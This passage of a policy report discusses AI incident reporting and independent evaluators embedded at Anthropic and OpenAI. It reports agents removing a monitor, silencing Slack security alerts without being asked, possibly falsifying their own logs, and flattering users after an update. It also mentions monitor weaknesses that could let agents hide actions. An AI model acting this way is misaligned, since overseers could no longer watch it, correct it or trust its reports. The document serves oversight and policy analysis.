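The case would be harder to classify if the agent had arguably been following instructions. In another event that OpenAI disclosed, GPT-6.1 Sol turned off automatic security alerts on the messaging service Slack because it had earlier been told not to send Slack messages to OpenAI's team. No one had asked it to silence the alerts, but a company could claim that it was following orders. If Astra had removed the monitor because of instructions an attacker had hidden in a web page, the agencies would treat the removal as instructed, not as a control incident, even though the user would have lost the same monitor.

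None of the laws in the table would clearly have required a report on Astra's action. The EU rules require a report only when there is serious harm. California's rule on deception requires one only when the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it is doubtful that one missing monitor shows that. The public learned of the action because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

The TechRadar writer objects that the practices give no advice to outside organisations that agents attack, although such attacks made up about half of the cases he counted. He also says the agencies leave out login and access-token records, which agents can't write themselves. His company works in security, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but his second complaint seems right because these records can expose an agent that falsifies its own logs. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response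 Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate guidance for misuse, malfunctions and other unintended harm. That guidance may suit a case like the sycophantic update better.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders could also look for problems before anyone is harmed. An embedded evaluator is an independent researcher who works inside an AI company with roughly the same access as an employee to its systems, staff and documents. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already work on site at the organisations they oversee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

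The best argument for embedding evaluators is that some faults are almost impossible to find from outside. During METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026, its researcher found that changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so monitors were much less likely to read it. METR called this "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. METR (2026) also reported that none of the weaknesses it found severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage risk.

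CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports similar results from a pilot at OpenAI, to which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

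Access to training runs could also help investigators explain why an incident happened. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. They could then retrain a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR and Redwood had much less access when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Charnock and colleagues note that they couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

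In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, under Anthropic's terms, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

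OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

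The main objection is that the companies choose their evaluators and can limit what the evaluators publish. The evaluators in the OpenAI pilot gave the company a 61-page report, but they had agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Commercial ties are another concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first named evaluator, and already runs a joint business group with it. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it depends on the companies for access and for free use of their models.

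This dependence hasn't kept METR from criticising them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. That is encouraging, though an evaluator working on site has more to lose if the company withdraws access.

Employees also have to feel free to talk. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, says that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the dismissals could make other staff more cautious about talking.

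The teams are also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier AI company, and that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Legal duties would be harder for a company to abandon than a voluntary pilot. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. That audit covers compliance with the law, however, and may be less thorough.

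Even a larger team would see little of how models behave with the public. METR has no access to customer data at Anthropic, and OpenAI's initial assessments focus on training and internal use. If another update made a model flatter millions of people, the first warning would probably still come from users.
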